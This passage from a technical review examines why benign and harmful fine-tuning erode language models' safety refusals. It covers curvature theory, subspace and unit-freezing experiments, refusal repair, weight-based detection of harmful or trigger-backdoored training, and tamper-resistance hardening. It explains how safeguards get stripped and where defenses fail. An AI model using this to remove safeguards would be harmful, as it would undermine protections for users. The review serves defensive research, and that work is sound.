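The slope along s is zero at the start, so the first update does not change safety. Once m has grown, the last term makes the slope nonzero and s starts to fall, reaching about −0.0009 at t = 0.1 and −0.0035 at t = 0.2. The safety loss is proportional to s², so it grows 14-fold between those two times, close to the predicted 16. It grows only about fivefold between t = 1 and t = 2 and then levels off, because the fine-tuning loss is lowest at s ≈ −0.21. If we replace the 0.2 in the last term with 0, s never changes.

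The paper argues that this kind of drift undermines methods that steer updates away from sensitive directions. However, its drift calculation describes ordinary gradient descent. If a trainer removes the sensitive component from every update, the model can't drift in those directions. The remaining danger is that the sensitive directions themselves rotate during training, though the paper accepts that a method that tracked them might still work.

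### How much of the argument holds

The Princeton team's conclusion that the erosion of safety is "structurally inevitable" applies only to models and tasks that meet all three requirements. The team never measured γ, the strength of the coupling. The two-weight model shows that there is no drift without coupling, and if the coupling is weak, the drift may be too small to matter. The theorem gives a lower bound on the damage, but not the value of that bound for any real model.

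The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that can be as large as a constant times t³, which for small t is bigger than t⁴ (ten times bigger at t = 0.1, if the constants are equal). The lower bound can then fall below zero, where it is uninformative because the safety loss is never negative. A slight initial overlap with the sensitive directions causes a similar problem, because it produces drift proportional to t, which outweighs t² early on. When the team allows the sensitive directions to rotate, the result also requires the coupling to exceed another constant, which nobody has measured. The proof therefore doesn't establish the fourth-power pattern, though it may well appear in some real models.

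A model can have a large Δu and still refuse. Δu measures any change in the probabilities of the answers, including a switch from one polite refusal to another, as happened in the noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

The team tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. An automated judge scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The table gives the average scores after LoRA fine-tuning and after fine-tuning all the weights.

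| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, LoRA | Qwen3, all weights | Llama-3.2, LoRA | Llama-3.2, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper concludes that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but its figures include two exceptions. Llama-3.2 scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics. Of the three benign datasets, mathematics did the most damage to Qwen3 and, on average, the least to Llama-3.2, so a task that is risky for one model can be nearly harmless for another. The training settings may explain some of the difference between the models, because Qwen3 was trained with steps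 twice as large.

The team also computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from the weight changes in each fine-tuned model. When all the weights were trained, harmful data mostly gave higher scores than benign data, though a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their harmful effect did not stand out clearly. With LoRA, the score didn't track harmfulness well. These results partly support the idea that damage depends on movement in the sensitive directions. They don't test the acceleration argument, because the score uses only the total change in the weights, not how they changed during training.

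### Whether safety is sharp or flat

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples of refusals. In most layers, this lowered the highest curvature of refusal behaviour about a hundredfold. On this evidence, safety training makes the surface flatter, whereas the Princeton team attributes the fragility of safety to sharp curvature.

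Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one block of the last layer, compared with about 1.2-fold for a science quiz. They conclude that benign fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm in place but disrupts the late step that turns it into a refusal. This would also explain why they could repair refusals with a few safety examples.

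Two of their tests examined the model's internal state. In the first, they decoded it layer by layer and found that the signal for refusing still rose after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying rose higher, which supports their account. In the second, they copied the last layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This figure is less informative than it looks, because after the last layer the network does little except convert the activity into word scores, so copying the activity is almost the same as copying the answer.

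Guo and colleagues also dispute the idea that a few unusual examples do the damage. Earlier researchers had found that some benign examples push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues call these high-conflict examples, and report that high-conflict, low-conflict and randomly chosen sets all did comparable damage. Their results table doesn't include the high-conflict sets, and the other figures vary more than "comparable" suggests. In five of six comparisons, low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones. In one, 54.2% of harmful requests succeeded after training on low-conflict examples, compared with 83.0% after training on random ones. But the share was above 52% in every case, so choosing low-conflict examples didn't prevent the damage.

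The two teams agree more than their wording suggests, because "sharp" can refer to how concentrated the curvature is and "flat" to its absolute size. If safety training divided every curvature by 100, the surface would become much flatter, but each direction's share would stay the same. Both teams found that a few directions account for much of the curvature. In Guo and colleagues' starting model, the sharpest direction in each block held 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for the science quiz.

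The method of measuring F also matters. The theory averages over answers sampled from the model, but Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals, so their result depends heavily on how likely the model already was to give those refusals. For example, suppose a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, and a single score controls p. The gradient of log p with respect to this score is 1 − p, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p. Averaging the squared gradients over the model's own answers gives p(1 − p), while averaging over refusals alone gives (1 − p)².

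| Probability of refusing | Model's own answers: p(1 − p) | Fixed refusals: (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If safety training raises the probability of refusing from 10% to 99%, the curvature falls by a factor of 9 under the theory's definition and by a factor of 8,100 when measured on fixed refusals. If fine-tuning then lowers the probability to 50%, the curvature rises 25-fold by the first measure and 2,500-fold by the second. Some of the flattening that Guo and colleagues observed, and some of the later sharpening, may therefore just reflect how likely refusals were at each stage. Their test requests came from the data used for the extra safety training, so the model would have been especially likely to refuse them. The Princeton team's experiments also used fixed safe answers, which departs from that team's theory in the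 same way.

A basin can have a flat floor and a steep edge, like those Peng and colleagues found. Curvature at the centre doesn't show how far away the edge is.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow one model from before safety training, through it, and on through benign fine-tuning. At each stage they could compute F from the model's own answers, using harmful requests that no training had covered, and report both the absolute curvature and its concentration. They would also have to measure the coupling. The Princeton team considers the second-order calculation too expensive, but the theory needs only the product Hg, which one can estimate from two gradients:

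Hg ≈ [g(θ + hg) − g(θ)] / h, for a small number h

Finding the sensitive directions would still take a lot of work. If the theory is right, tasks with stronger coupling should do more damage, and the safety loss should grow for a while at roughly the fourth power of training time. If routing changes in the last layers are the main cause, protecting those layers during fine-tuning should preserve refusals better than protecting the same number of weights elsewhere.

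### What the damage depends on

Guo and colleagues' results are also the best evidence in this report on whether benign fine-tuning has to weaken refusals. The table covers the two models as released, without the extra safety training. "Success" is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, and "knowledge" is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell gives the figure before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and after fine-tuning on 5,000.

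| Model and method | Success | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, all weights | 6.2% → 75.4% → 71.2% | 68.6 → 55.0 → 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1, LoRA | 6.2% → 2.4% → 44.8% | 68.6 → 68.2 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, all weights | 7.3% → 63.6% → 57.9% | 74.3 → 69.7 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3% → 4.5% → 9.1% | 74.3 → 74.2 → 71.7 |

After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples, both models were slightly safer than before. After 5,000 examples, Qwen2.5 had lost very little safety, while Llama-3.1 had become much less safe. Fine-tuning all the weights destroyed refusals within 100 examples, but it also lowered Llama-3.1's general knowledge score by more than 13 points. After 5,000 examples, that score was close to 25, which is what guessing among four options would give. This was not a successful customization, because the settings damaged the whole model, though refusals suffered first and most.

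LoRA doesn't always do less damage than full fine-tuning. In the Princeton experiments, the two did about equal damage to the small Qwen3 model. Guo and colleagues also didn't report how well the model learned the Alpaca data with each method. LoRA may have preserved refusals partly by changing the model less, and a customer would care whether the model had still learned as much. A fair test would compare refusals once both methods had reached the same score on the new task.

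In the Alpaca runs that Chen and colleagues measured, cutting the step size by a factor of 3.3 reduced the distance the weights moved by a factor of about 12. This fits the finding in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues) that better training settings prevent much of the loss of safety. Searching for flatter regions during fine-tuning also helped, though less than LoRA did. With this search, the attack success rate after 100 examples was 63.3% for Llama-3.1 and 32.7% for Qwen2.5, and by 5,000 examples it had risen to between 60% and 69% for both.

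The content of the training data matters as much as the settings. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Vicuna on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, and both models still refused nearly every harmful request. The safe examples restore refusals when they start to weaken. A provider or a cooperative customer can add such examples, but they don't protect against someone who wants to remove the refusals.

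Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore weakens refusals often enough to give premise 4 some support. But the effect varied from no measurable loss of safety to an almost complete one, depending on the task, the size and number of the training steps, the method and the model.

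## Whether safety and useful skills can be separated inside a model

Premise 4 is that useful and harmful learning use the same parts of a model. The fine-tuning experiments test this only indirectly, by training a model and counting its refusals. Researchers who have looked for these parts inside models disagree about whether safety is mixed in with everything else the model does or occupies a small or distinct region. They disagree partly because "separable" can refer to three different properties.

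### Three kinds of separability

Stored behaviour is separable if someone can change a model's refusals without changing its skills. Training updates are separable if someone can distinguish the weight changes made by harmful training from those made by useful training, or remove one kind from a mixture of both. Learning routes are separable if a developer can build a model that learns harmful tasks slowly or not at all, but learns useful ones as quickly as before.

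The claim that protection always reduces adaptability is about the routes by which a model learns. A model with two weights, x and y, shows why separable behaviour and separable updates don't settle whether it is true. Both weights start at 0. The model complies with harmful requests once x + y reaches 1, and a useful task needs y to fall to −1. Raising x alone to 1 switches off the refusals without affecting the useful task, so the stored behaviour is separable. Harmful training with the loss ½(x + y − 1)² moves both weights equally and ends at (½, ½), while useful training ends at (0, −1), so the two updates are also easy to tell apart.

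If the developer freezes x, harmful training moves y to 1 instead. With a step size of 0.1, it closes 90% of the gap in 22 steps rather than 11. Freezing y as well would stop harmful training, but then nobody could teach the model the useful task, so the learning routes in this model are not separable.

### Looking for safety directions in the weights

The most direct evidence for overlap comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They worked with five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion weights. For each table of weights, they subtracted the base model's values from the chat model's and broke the difference into components, ordered by size. The directions of the k largest components span a candidate "safety subspace". If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, the part of a later update Δ that lies inside the subspace is

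UUᵀΔ

and the part outside it is Δ − UUᵀΔ.

The team fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, tested the resulting model, and repeated this with random subspaces as a control. A subspace specific to safety should contain much of the harmful update and little of the mathematical one.

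Measured by size, the subspace contained the same share of both, and no more than a random subspace did. But its directions had more effect than random ones. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions. The mathematics score is accuracy on grade-school problems, and the harmfulness score is an automated judge's average rating from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Random half | Leading half | Whole update |
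|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, mathematics | 13% | 22% | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 47% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Llama-2 7B, mathematics | 20% | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions make all learning more effective, whether useful or harmful. That fits Llama-3.2 1B well but Llama-2 7B less well. In Llama-2 7B, the leading half produced 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 25% for a random half. For the gain in mathematics, the figures were 60% and 50%. The leading directions in that model therefore seem to matter more for harmful learning than for useful learning.

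The team also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and tried to filter out the harmful part. Removing the leading safety directions worked no better than removing random ones. The team describes this as a strict trade-off, in which any gain in safety brings a proportional loss of usefulness, but in their figures the balance differed between models. With half of the directions removed, Llama-2 7B kept half of its gain in mathematics and less than a third of the rise in harmfulness, while Qwen2.5 7B kept about a seventh of the gain and nearly half of the rise.

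### Comparing updates and activations

To see which updates resemble each other, the team measured how far their main directions overlap. If the columns of Q and R are the main directions of two updates,

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of QᵀR) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap is 1 if one set of directions lies within the span of the other and 0 if the two are at right angles. In 100 dimensions, two planes that share one axis and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, while two random planes have an expected overlap of 0.02.

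If safety had its own region in a model, safety training and harmful training should overlap there, because they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. But in the chat models, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematical one. In versions that the team trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the safety update and the mathematical one.

A similar test measured the models' internal activity on 5,000 prompts from each of three sets: competition mathematics, harmful questions from BeaverTails, and toxic statements from ToxiGen. It used the internal state at each layer for the last generated token. The activity for every pair of sets overlapped more than chance would predict. In some cases, the mathematics prompts overlapped more with a harmful set than the two harmful sets did with each other.

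These results count against a defence that removes a fixed set of directions. They don't show that the model treats harmful and useful material alike, because overlap between subspaces doesn't measure where points lie within them. For example, one group of internal states might lie near (1, 0.2) and another near (1, −0.2). Both groups lie in the same plane, but the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes them. Refusing and complying could even be opposite ends of one direction, and the overlap would still be 1. Zhang and colleagues' simple classifier, which recognized harmful answers from internal states even after fine-tuning, shows that such a difference can exist in practice.

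The method also ranks directions by size, so it can miss a small direction with a large effect on refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusals in a given model, but they reject the idea of a stable subspace that affects only safety. They also tested only linear subspaces, so a curved boundary between safe and harmful behaviour remains possible.

Some of the comparisons had other weaknesses. The team's own safety-trained Llama-2 7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model, so its safety update contained little safety. ToxiGen and BeaverTails differ in form as well as content, which may have lowered the overlap between the two harmful sets. Mathematics was also the only useful skill the models learned.

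### Freezing the units that matter for safety

Li and Kim (2024) are more optimistic in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They argue that a model able to fulfil a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and to give a few standard refusals. A small part of the model might be enough for that.

They looked for this part among the model's units, meaning its neurons and channels, and scored each unit by

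importance = variance of the unit's activity × squared length of its outgoing weights

Li and Kim calculated each unit's score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then sorted the units by the difference. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of the units served only safety, 13.3% served only ordinary tasks, 14.8% served neither, and the remaining 70% or so served both. The analysis is therefore evidence for both a small safety component and extensive sharing of units between safety and ordinary tasks. When they fine-tuned the model on the Dolly instructions, more than half of the safety-only units came to serve ordinary tasks too.

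To prevent this, they froze the important units during fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests whose answers got the worst possible rating.

| Model and training data | Before | Nothing frozen | Safety-only units and top 6% of shared units frozen | Safety-only and all shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
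| Llama-3 8B, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3 8B, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

Freezing preserved safety fairly well in Llama-2 but much less in Llama-3. It had little effect on general skills. After training on Dolly, Llama-3 scored 68.4% on school mathematics with freezing and 66.9% without, and its general knowledge score hardly differed. Training loss was no higher than in ordinary fine-tuning, but Li and Kim had doubled the number of passes through the data for the frozen models, so the experiment doesn't show that these models remained equally quick to customize.

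Wei and colleagues found that freezing safety-critical weights gave little protection. Li and Kim attribute their better result to freezing whole units rather than individual weights. They also compared their method with LoRA and two other methods that train few parameters, and those three weakened safety more than full fine-tuning did. A closer control would freeze the same number of randomly chosen units.

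Although Li and Kim call their tests fine-tuning attacks, all the training data were benign. The results therefore concern accidental damage to refusals, since benign data doesn't specifically train the model to stop refusing. Training on harmful data may weaken refusals by changing units that aren't frozen, and anyone who has downloaded the model can unfreeze the rest.

### Repairing refusals after fine-tuning

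Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, found that restoring a model's refusals after it had learned a new task left the new skill mostly intact. If learning the task had used up the same capacity that refusals need, restoring them should have destroyed the skill.

Their method starts from a model that has lost some of its safety through fine-tuning on Dolly. It raises the loss on harmful examples while trying to keep the loss on the new task within 0.1 of its value after fine-tuning. The direction of the change is

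H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the curvature of the loss on the new task. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the step long where the new task is insensitive and short where it is sensitive.

Suppose the task loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the gradient g of the loss on harmful examples is 1 in both. A curvature-aware step moves 0.01 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one. It raises the harmful loss by about 1.01 and the task loss by ½(10 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 1²) ≈ 0.05. A plain gradient step that raises the harmful loss by the same amount moves 0.505 in both directions and raises the task loss by about 1.29, roughly 25 times as much. The curvature-aware step's advantage depends on having a direction that is flat for the task but still affects safety.

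The table shows each model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with LoRA, and after the repair. The new-task figures are losses on Dolly, so lower is better.

| Model | Harmful answers | Loss on new task | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% → 25.5% → 3.0% | 1.9 → 1.2 → 1.3 | 75.2% → 72.4% → 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% → 24.7% → 1.5% | 3.6 → 1.2 → 1.4 | 76.4% → 60.2% → 75.1% |
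| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% → 21.4% → 0.0% | 2.5 → 1.1 → 1.3 | 20.1% → 19.6% → 22.1% |

The repair removed between 8% and 14% of the models' gains on the new task. It was less complete after full fine-tuning, where the share of harmful answers fell from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama-2. Llama-3.1 also remained vulnerable to a harmful opening of four tokens, which succeeded 63.0% of the time after the repair, compared with 78.4% before it and 47.4% in the original model.

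For comparison, Bach and colleagues tested SaLoRA, an earlier method that keeps new learning at right angles to the model's existing safety features. It held harmful answers to 8.1% for Llama-3.1 and 3.4% for Qwen, and both models learned the new task as well as with ordinary LoRA. This is some evidence against Ponkshe and colleagues' prediction that such methods can't reduce harm without a comparable loss of usefulness, and it suggests that a subspace can be useful in a defence even if it isn't purely about safety.

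Part of the repair may have a simpler cause than the theory suggests. Besides taking the curvature-aware step, each round shrinks the weights that LoRA added, which moves the model back towards its original state. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues show that discarding half of an update to Llama-2 can remove more of the harm than of the new skill. Testing the shrinking alone would show how much the curvature-aware step contributes.

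### A landscape that hardly changed

Bach and colleagues explain the success of the repair by arguing that fine-tuning leaves the landscape for harmful content almost intact. They moved the weights of Llama-3 8B along two directions, over a grid of 20 by 20 points, and calculated the loss on 32 examples at each point. They then compared the curvature of the resulting surfaces before and after fine-tuning:

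difference = (1 − |correlation between the two sets of curvatures|) × 100%

The difference was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. A second comparison, described as using LoRA fine-tuning, gave 12.79% and 71.98%. The difference was again smaller for harmful content, but it was almost nine times as large as in the first comparison, so 1.46% is not typical of models in general.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) also calculated each model's loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. On harmful examples, the correlation between the two losses was between 0.85 and 0.995 for the three models in the published version. The preprint also included weaker correlations of 0.771 for Mistral and 0.799 for Gemma 2. On other data, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. Bach and colleagues argue that harmful content must be special, because unfamiliarity alone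 would have produced high correlations for every dataset that differed from the training data.

Llama-3.1's share of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%, yet its losses on harmful examples had a correlation of 0.995. A measure that stays nearly constant while safety changes this much is not tracking refusals closely. Correlations also ignore scale, so if the curvature doubled everywhere, the reported difference would still be zero. The repaired models are better evidence than the loss landscape that safety and useful skills can be separated.

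These results show that a model can have most of a new skill and most of its old refusals at the same time. This is evidence that benign customization doesn't have to permanently reduce safety. But repairing the refusals doesn't make them harder for an attacker to remove.

### Recognizing harmful training from the weights

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested whether someone could recognize harmful training from the weights alone. For each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they made reference copies trained only to comply with harmful requests, only to refuse them, or only on benign tasks. C is the average update of the harmful copies. N is the average for the other two groups, with equal weight for each. They then described an unknown update as a mixture:

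update ≈ cC + nN, with c and n at least zero

score = c / (c + n)

They trained 760 further copies on datasets with 0% to 100% harmful examples. The score ranked these copies almost perfectly by the share of harmful examples in their training data, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 (1 would be a perfect ranking).

More harmful examples also mean more harmful requests, so the score might have responded to the subject matter. To rule this out, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of model copies on the same requests in the same order and changed only the answers, from compliance to refusal. The score was higher for a copy trained to comply than for one trained to refuse about 99% of the time. It also rose with the success rate of attacks on the models, though less closely (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93).

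This is compatible with the large overlaps that Ponkshe and colleagues found, because two updates can use the same main directions in different proportions, and the score measures the proportions.

The method works best on kinds of training it has references for. When Bao and colleagues trained models to misbehave only in response to a secret trigger, the score identified the altered model 23% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding examples of such models to the references raised this to 72%. All the tests used training on sample answers, mostly under controlled conditions, and reinforcement learning might leave a different trace.

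A company that hosts other people's models could use the score to decide which ones to examine. The score is computed from finished weights, so it doesn't affect how well a model learns a useful task or how quickly it learns a harmful one. Updates can be easy to recognize even if nobody can block the harmful ones in advance.

### Which routes remain open

None of the four studies directly tested whether learning routes are separable. Ponkshe and colleagues divided updates into parts after training had finished. This shows which parts mattered, but not how training would have gone without them from the start. Li and Kim restricted training from the start, but only with benign data. Bach and colleagues intervened after the damage had occurred, and Bao and colleagues only examined the results.

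Bao and colleagues compared the direction that distinguishes harmful training from other training under LoRA with the corresponding direction under full fine-tuning. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the cosine similarity was between 0.003 and 0.006, so the two directions were almost at right angles. In OLMo it was 0.951. At least in the first three models, harmful training seems able to produce similar behaviour through very different changes to the weights, so blocking one of these changes might not prevent the other.

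Models also seem able to learn useful skills through different sets of units. Li and Kim trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca while changing only the 20% of units that had contributed least to its abilities. It did better than after full fine-tuning on school mathematics (13.4% against 8.8%) and slightly better in the first turn of a conversation test, but worse on general knowledge (33.7% against 37.8%). The partly frozen models again had twice as many passes through the data as the fully fine-tuned ones. The base model also had no safety training, and Li and Kim didn't try to teach it anything harmful through the same units.

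Premise 4 is therefore well supported as a description of ordinary training. Most of the important units in Llama-2 serve both safety and useful skills, and the main directions of useful and harmful updates overlap. But the claim that protection always reduces adaptability also requires that every change that blocks harmful learning blocks useful learning too, including useful learning that could have happened in another way.

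A developer who wants both protection and adaptability has to block every easy way to train a model into harmful behaviour while keeping at least one easy way to teach it each useful skill. To test whether an altered model meets this requirement, researchers would have to compare how quickly it learns harmful and useful tasks, and let the person doing the harmful training choose the method and settings and unfreeze any weights.

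## Making a model resist harmful training only

A model that learned useful tasks at the usual speed but harmful ones much more slowly would show that shallow safety and easy customization are different properties. Research groups have been trying to build such a model since 2022, under the names immunization, tamper resistance and preemptive unlearning. Here, "hardening" refers to all of these methods, which change a model before its release so that harmful fine-tuning becomes slow, expensive or useless.

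### What a hardened model has to do

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a successful defence against an attacker who has the model's weights, enough harmful data, and a training budget too small to train a language model from scratch. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of the attacker's training, and φ the highest level the developer will accept.

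1. Resistance: in the strong form, f(t) ≤ φ however long the attacker trains. In the weak form, f(t) stays below φ only for a certain number of steps, which the developer tries to push beyond the attacker's budget.
2. Stability: the hardened model, as released, does ordinary tasks about as well as the original.
3. Generalization: the resistance also holds for harmful data that the developer didn't have, either more examples of the same kind of harm or, more ambitiously, other kinds.
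4. Trainability: on a harmless task, the hardened model reaches about the same score as the original in about the same number of steps, so that |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε for some small ε.

Stability, which earlier sections called utility, is not evidence of trainability, because a model can do ordinary tasks well and still be very hard to teach anything new.

Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. They still highlight it because people want to fine-tune models for business and research and would have a strong incentive to undo a defence that got in their way. To test trainability, they recommend tasks that the model does badly before training, such as turning text into structured data, because a high score on a task it could already do might involve no learning. To test resistance, they recommend trying step sizes ranging from too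 small to teach the model anything to large enough to ruin it.

### The first attempts

In 2022, Henderson and colleagues trained "self-destructing models" against a simulated attacker. Their method trains a copy of the model on the harmful task and adjusts the original so that the copy performs badly. In a small experiment with a BERT-style model, the harmful task was to infer a person's gender from a short biography, and the useful task was to infer their profession. The method largely prevented the model from learning to infer gender and did not harm its ability to infer profession.

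Representation noising, which Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, pushes the internal states that harmful text produces in a model towards random noise, so that later fine-tuning has less to build on. They reported that the treated model could still learn harmless tasks. The same year, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues extended the use of simulated attacks to large language models with TAR (tampering attack resistance). TAR repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks and updates the original weights so that the safeguard survives them, while another part of the objective preserves ordinary behaviour. They reported that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and that the model kept its benign capabilities, though the second result is mainly about utility. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* cites later tests that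 found only limited robustness in defences of this kind.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examined why such methods resist harmful training. The resistance seems to come from a loss surface that is unusually flat for the harmful data in particular. The methods had not made the surface sharper everywhere, since several of the hardened models could still learn unrelated tasks, which general sharpening would have obstructed. This is encouraging for selectivity, but methods that had worked before failed consistently once the researchers increased the curvature again.

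### The condition number

Flatness on its own doesn't slow an attacker who can take bigger steps. As in the two-weight bowl described at the start, the steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest direction then determines how long training takes. What counts is the ratio of the two, called the condition number:

κ = largest curvature / smallest curvature

For a loss that curves upwards in every direction, there is a standard guarantee for gradient descent. If w* is the best setting of the weights and wₜ the setting after t steps, then with a suitable fixed step size

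‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

To guarantee a hundredfold drop in squared error, t must be at least ln 100 / −ln(1 − 1/κ), which is 44 steps at κ = 10 and about 4,600 at κ = 1,000. On an exactly quadratic bowl, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum along the flattest direction by 1 − 1/κ, and so multiplies the squared error by (1 − 1/κ)². This halves the counts to 22 and about 2,300, as in the toy example.

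Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned this into a method of hardening. They want κ to be high for the harmful task and low for the useful one. Their theory covers an attacker who leaves most of the model alone and trains only a final linear layer on top of it. If the rest of the model is linear too, it multiplies the table of inputs X by a matrix θ, and the attacker looks for the final weights w that minimize

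‖Xθw − Y‖²

where Y holds the labels. Up to a constant factor, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to w is

H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

The curvature depends on the inputs and θ but not on the labels, which appear only in terms that are linear or constant in w. The developer controls only θ.

### Why similar inputs are a problem

The same θ can help one task and hinder another. Suppose the inputs have two features. In the useful data, the first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and in the harmful data the variances are reversed. On the raw inputs, κ is 100 for both tasks. Now let θ multiply the first feature by 0.1, which divides its variance by 100. The useful task's curvatures become 1 and 1, so its κ falls to 1. The harmful task's curvatures become 0.01 and 100, so its κ rises to 10,000.

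If the harmful data had variances of 90 and 1 instead, the same θ would give the harmful task curvatures of 0.9 and 1. That task's κ would be about 1.1, and both tasks would be easy to learn.

No other θ gets around this. For each direction in the space of inputs, divide the variance of the harmful data by the variance of the useful data, and let R be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. Then for every invertible θ

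κ(harmful) ≤ R × κ(useful)

Because θ stretches or shrinks both datasets together, it can't change their ratio in any direction. R is 10,000 in the first example and about 1.1 in the second. If the two datasets have the same covariance, R is 1 and the two condition numbers are equal whatever the developer does.

That rules out a kind of selectivity that people might want. Suppose one laboratory labels a set of protein sequences by how well they would work as medicines, and another labels the same sequences by how toxic they are. In this linear setting, a developer can't give the two tasks different curvature. They might still take different numbers of steps, because the labels determine how far and in which directions the weights have to move, but a high κ would make both equally liable to train slowly. Zheng and colleagues likewise point out that if the main directions of the two datasets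 line up perfectly, no θ can maximize one condition number while lowering the other.

### What condition-number hardening achieved

To train θ, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss. One lowers κ for the useful task. The other, which raises κ for the harmful task, is

1 / (½ × average of the squared curvatures − ½ × smallest squared curvature)

This penalty gets smaller as the flattest direction falls further below the rest. The paper proves that a small enough step on either penalty alone moves its condition number the right way, but it has no such proof for both penalties combined with the ordinary loss.

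In one test, the useful task was to predict a house's plot size and the harmful task was to predict its sale price, using data with 79 input features. The two tasks used houses from different planning zones, so the inputs differed as well as the labels. The table shows how much each method multiplied the condition numbers.

| Method | Harmful task | Useful task |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the harmful task only | × 90 | × 72 |
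| IMMA, an earlier method with a simulated attacker | × 7.1 | × 3.5 |
| Direct optimization of both condition numbers | × 1.5 | × 0.016 |
| Both penalties | × 18.9 | × 0.053 |

Penalizing the harmful task alone made the useful task almost as badly conditioned. The four-premise argument predicts this link between protection and lost adaptability, but including the useful task in the objective was enough to remove it here. Across 90 pairs of handwritten-digit recognition tasks, the full method raised κ for the harmful task 6.3-fold on average and cut κ for the useful task to 0.15 of its former value.

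Zheng and colleagues then hardened two image classifiers against learning to recognize car models or identify the country where a photograph was taken. The useful task was classifying ImageNet photographs, which both classifiers could already do. For the older network, ResNet18, κ rose 2.4-fold for cars and 3.3-fold for countries, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4% and 65.0%, respectively. For a vision transformer, κ rose 7.9-fold and 20.9-fold, and accuracy rose slightly from 81.8% to 82.8% and 83.2%.

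In all these tests, the attacker trained only the last layer, but someone with the weights can train every layer. The useful task was also always one that the developer had specified in advance and trained the model to do. Rosati and colleagues define trainability as covering any harmless task, including ones the developer may never have thought of.

### Plateaus

A high condition number isn't enough even against plain gradient descent, because the guarantee above sets only a limit on how slow training can be. Take a harmful loss of

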